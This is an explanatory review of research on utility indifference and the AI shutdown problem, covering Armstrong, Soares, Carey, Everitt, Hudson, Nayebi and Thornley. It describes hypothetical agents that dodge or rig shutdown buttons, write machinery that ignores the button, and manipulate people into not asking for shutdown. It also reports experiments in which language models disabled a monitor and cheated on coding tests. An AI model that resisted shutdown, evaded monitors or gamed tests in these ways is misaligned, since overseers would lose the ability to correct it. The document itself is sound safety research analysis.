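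Effective disbelief makes the agent reckless about Z. Suppose Z is a fair coin landing heads, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. The bet loses 499.5 on average, but the agent accepts it because its reward on heads is c whether or not it bets.

The 2015 agent does the same thing with its shutdown button. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent that wants paperclips and can place a sealed bet on whether anyone will press the button. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses it and destroys a million if somebody does. Nobody will open the bet until long after the button has stopped mattering, so the bet can't affect the chance of a press. The agent takes the bet no matter how likely a press is.

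Armstrong's 2010 agent acts as if the wire from its button were certain to block the signal. If the agent can tamper with the wire, the lottery trick works again. The agent makes sure that somebody presses the button, and rigs the wire to block the signal only if its ticket wins. If the wire is independent of everything else, a blocked signal gives no information about the ticket, and the agent has no obvious way to exploit the wire, though this doesn't prove that no way exists.

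Even with an independent wire, the agent bets terribly on the wire itself. Suppose the signal has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being blocked. The agent could ensure a press and offer a businessperson all its assets if the signal gets through, in return for ten times as much if it doesn't. The agent regards this as a certain win, but it will almost certainly lose everything. That may be tolerable for an agent that answers questions in a box, but it's a serious weakness in one that handles money among people who know how it works.

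### Can an agent be indifferent and bet sensibly?

*An Impossibility Proof* shows that this conflict isn't peculiar to Armstrong's designs. It sets out two conditions on an agent with utility function U that should be indifferent to some event:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

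In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a little extra to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He is also a very persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. The agent is supposed to be indifferent to who wins.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
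|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sensible betting favours a bet on Southland, 0.8 against 0.1. But sending that bet to Southland is better by 0.1 whoever wins, so weak indifference favours sending it there. Once the courier is going to Southland, sensible betting favours a bet on Northland. That bet would be better by 0.1 whoever wins if the courier took it to Northland, which is the option the agent started with, so the agent's preferences are circular.

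The proof assumes that the agent has no circular preferences and that it meets both conditions in every decision it could face. The agent must also be able to change the event's probability. If it can't, an action that is better whether or not the event happens always has higher expected utility, so an ordinary maximiser meets both conditions. The result covers any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes, because the same four options can then be set up. The proof doesn't show how often a real agent would face such a choice.

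The post derives weak indifference from a more intuitive condition, which is that the agent is indifferent between two actions if they have equal expected utility when the event happens and equal expected utility when it doesn't. Suppose action A is better than action B in both cases, and a third action C has the same expected utility as A in each case but makes the event as likely as B does. An agent that bets sensibly prefers C to B. By the intuitive condition, it is indifferent between A and C, so it prefers A to B.

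To apply the example to shutdown, let a Northland victory mean that nobody presses the button. Then the 2015 agent considers only the utilities for a Northland victory and picks the top row. It makes a press 90% likely while betting that there won't be one, so its expected utility is 0.1. An agent with history-based compensation counts both outcomes and has an expected utility of 0.8. But it isn't indifferent, because it would rather bet on Southland via Northland than via Southland, even though betting on Southland via Southland is better whoever wins.

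Bob faces the same choice if his reward includes a bet that Alice won't press her button. He has a reason to stop her if the device doesn't refund a lost stake, and he will accept any odds if it does. An agent can also have a stake in the press without a formal bet. If people who press its button also tend to wreck its work, it has that stake from the start, and compensating it only for the change of goal won't remove it.

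In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) also proves three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *An Impossibility Proof* recommends looking for designs that break one of its two conditions in clear and limited ways, which seems more promising than hoping to keep both.

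It isn't obvious that a designer should want an AI to meet the sane pure bets condition in full. A commenter on the post imagines an AI whose task is to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies and show people the results, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. A press of the shutdown button might be almost equally unlikely under both plans. If the details make the chances exactly equal, the condition requires the AI to prefer the virus.

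## Does indifference make an agent corrigible?

Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent not to resist correction and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. They also want it to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault, and to stay correctable as it changes its own code or builds other agents. An indifferent agent has no reason to break its shutdown button or to repair it. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this and present corrigibility as a further goal in their 2018 paper.

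### Machinery that ignores the button

The 2015 agent, whose correction depends on its first action, can do something worse than neglect its button. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software that controls the heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the button would take slightly more work.

Suppose the project is worth 9.99 under the normal utility function if the machinery obeys the button, and 10 if it doesn't. After a press, the shutdown utility is 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps going.

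| Software | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction makes up for the entire loss of 1,000, so the agent is 0.01 better off with the careless software whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always makes this choice, no matter how small the gain in normal utility or how large the loss in shutdown utility. It would make the same choice when rewriting its own code or building a successor.

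This happens because the agent behaves exactly like a normal-utility maximiser until somebody presses the button, and a normal-utility maximiser would take the extra 0.01. Two of the five requirements for a shutdown agent, pursuing the normal goal and building only successors that obey the button, therefore conflict. Soares and colleagues ask how much effort the agent should spend on keeping its shutdown behaviour. Giving this absolute priority would not work, because the agent could then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

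They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, although it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. They don't explain how it avoids the failure, and the 2010 formula doesn't obviously do so. That formula compares worlds with the same history, which already includes the careless software by the time the button is pressed. The loss the software causes would therefore be in the average that the formula cancels.

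### Going round the button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a related problem in agents that learn what a person values from the person's instructions. Such an agent has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that carrying on would be bad. The agent loses this reason if it has the wrong reward function. In Carey's model, there is a 10% chance that a sign error has corrupted the reward function, and in half of those cases the faulty agent does harm worth −50. This contributes −2.5 to the person's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person's expected value is negative unless they can stop the faulty agent.

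Programming the agent to shut down on command solves this as long as the agent has to pass through a state where the person can give the command. If the faulty agent can avoid that state, it may do so. Carey tries to remove the motive to avoid it with a simple form of utility indifference, in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would expect to receive by carrying on from the button.

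Suppose this value is 10. If avoiding the button loses the agent 0.1, it goes to the button and lets the person shut it down. But the agent might gain 0.1 by avoiding the button, perhaps because it can use the button's parts or computing power for something else. It then avoids the button, because 10.1 is more than 10. Carey calls this version brittle because the person's safety depends on whether such a small difference is positive or negative.

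His suggested fix is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent could expect by avoiding shutdown, which is 10.1 here. The two options are then equal, so the agent could take either. The designer could tell it to defer to the person whenever there is a tie, but there would be a tie whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. It would then defer in all those situations, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

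Corrective rewards based on the agent's history also have this problem. On his way to Tower Bridge, Bob would accept a penny for the receiver that can redirect him.

### Does the person know enough to press it?

An agent that obeys every shutdown command can still be out of control if people don't know enough to give the command when they should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, say that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction, so it gains nothing by changing what the person says. But the agent has no incentive to preserve equipment that only matters during a shutdown, or to make sure the instruction it receives is the right one.

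They propose a stricter standard called shutdown instructability, with three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect carrying on to be worse for them than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down doesn't leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline, on average. This stops the agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off.

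Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent's score is its normal reward in a world where an outside intervention sets the instruction to "continue", plus its shutdown reward in a world where the intervention sets it to "shut down". The agent can't change how much either world counts, so it gains nothing by influencing the person. But it has to prepare for both worlds. In the construction example, software that obeys the button scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and software that ignores it scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent writes the software that obeys.

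This deals with the machinery, but it doesn't keep the person informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and asks for one exactly when they want it. If the agent manipulates them, they may fail to ask. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person if doing so brings any extra normal reward, and then obey whatever the person says. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is no better than if they had shut the agent down at the start. The agent changes the instruction only as a side effect, but indifference gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

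The same neutrality gives an indifferent agent no reason to volunteer a warning. If it discovers that its plan would cause a catastrophe, telling somebody would make shutdown more likely, and it gains nothing from that. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) removes the ban on causing shutdown requests from his statement of the problem, because he doesn't assume that it is bad for agents to encourage shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. He is right about warnings, but dropping the ban entirely would also allow an agent to provoke shutdown by doing harm. People want an agent to report dangers without creating them, but indifference removes the incentive to bring about shutdown by either means.

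### Several changes and several agents

People are unlikely to get an agent's goal right on the second try. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, therefore extends corrective rewards to allow a change of goal at every step. The agent always plans as if its current reward will never change again, so it neither resists the next correction nor prepares for it.

With several agents, compensating each one for its own interruptions doesn't stop it from learning to get the others interrupted. In Armstrong's example, two self-driving cars train on an icy track for a race on a tropical one. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Suppose Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning, but is certain to win if it forces Car 1 onto the ice. Car 1 loses no expected reward when this happens, since the controllers compensate it. But Car 2's expected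 reward rises from 0.4 to 1, so it learns to push Car 1 onto the ice, and Car 1 soon learns to do the same.

Armstrong's solution corrects both cars' rewards whenever the controllers brake either car. Car 1 receives 0.6 and Car 2 loses 0.6, so neither gains from the collision course. To calculate these corrections, the designer has to know what every agent would do under each set of rewards. David Manheim, a commenter on the post, pointed out that an agent that joined later could break the arrangement. For example, a third car whose owner didn't apply the correction would still gain from pushing the other two onto the ice.

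### How later proposals handle these gaps

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first lets the agent refuse any change to its goal without losing any reward, so it has no reason to spend effort disabling the button. The designer then rewards each action with the value it would have if the agent refused changes, whether or not it does refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and gives no weight to anything later. Suppose that going straight to a target is worth 10, and that a detour to disable the button loses 1. If the agent accepts changes, going straight earns 10 plus the bonus, and the detour earns at most 9 plus the bonus, so it goes straight and accepts. To cover successors, Hudson subtracts a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible, and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain by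 creating them. The penalty would outweigh the 0.01 in the construction example, but only if the designer can identify every action that creates such an agent, and Hudson doesn't offer a full definition. Carey's problem also remains. If dismantling the button brings a small gain, that gain is part of the action's value, and Hudson acknowledges that the agent has to lose at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

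Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the balance between two utilities with five ranked objectives: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't override the objectives above it. The framework covers successors by definition, since any agent that the first one creates inherits the same five objectives. The truthfulness objective helps keep people informed, but it only requires the agent's statements to be true, so an agent that says nothing satisfies it fully. Nayebi's proof that the design benefits people assumes that they already ask for a shutdown whenever they should. The best policy under these objectives is to wait for approval every time, which is close to the loss of autonomy that Carey wanted to avoid. Nayebi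 describes the framework as implementable in the 2025 version, but writes in the 2026 workshop version that it isn't a turn-key solution for current language models.

Thornley avoids compensation, since agents with no preference about how long they run have no reason to give anything up to run for longer. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small gridworlds. In one example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. The agent chooses between the two lengths at random, and Thorstad objects that it would do so however many coins the longer game offered. He calls this a high "safety tax", which is fair when people want the agent to keep working. Hudson separately objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. It could then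 prepare for commands that fail, much like an agent with a causal counterfactual reward. A lack of preference about length also doesn't make an agent keep people informed or build obedient successors, though Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem doesn't require either.

### Would this work in a trained system?

Armstrong's methods assume an explicit reward that the designer can rewrite, a known world model for calculating what the agent would have earned, and an agent that maximises the rewritten reward. These assumptions are a poor fit for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. Training uses an explicit reward, but the network may learn a different goal that earned just as much, or no consistent goal. A correction calculated from the training reward then compensates for the wrong quantity. For example, if a drinks robot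 has come to value the act of selling, compensating it for lost revenue won't make it indifferent to a person who stops the sales.

The known world model is also missing, but there is a partial substitute. Some training methods include a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward. Hudson suggests using its predictions in place of exact values, and a designer could estimate Armstrong's corrections in the same way. If the critic undervalued normal work by 0.5, however, each press would leave the agent 0.5 worse off, and it would again have a reason to prevent one.

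Hudson argues that training on transformed rewards would probably produce corrigible behaviour even in a network that doesn't maximise anything, because the training never reinforces making sacrifices to avoid an update. A similar argument applies to indifference, since a correct compensation scheme never rewards trying to influence whether the button is pressed. The argument is reasonable for situations that come up in training but weaker for others.

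The closest thing to a trained implementation of Armstrong's ideas is in the gridworld where a child asks its parents about careers. One agent there learned from a version of the policy counterfactual. Neither Carey and Everitt's review of earlier algorithms nor Hudson's mentions a language model trained with compensatory rewards.

Gridworld agents that Hudson trained with his own method usually behaved as intended in a shutdown task, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. He tested language models only by describing the goal in a prompt. He gave three models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When he also told them how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When he described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, although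 they still cheated about 92% of the time. So these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but the experiment doesn't show that training would give them one.

Researchers can test how a model responds to shutdown without knowing what it maximises, if anything. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and checked whether seven current models stopped. The models failed to comply with 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the requests in three sets of coding and computer tasks. These figures measure only whether a model obeys a request that has arrived, so a model could score perfectly and still be willing to go to great lengths to stop anyone from sending one.
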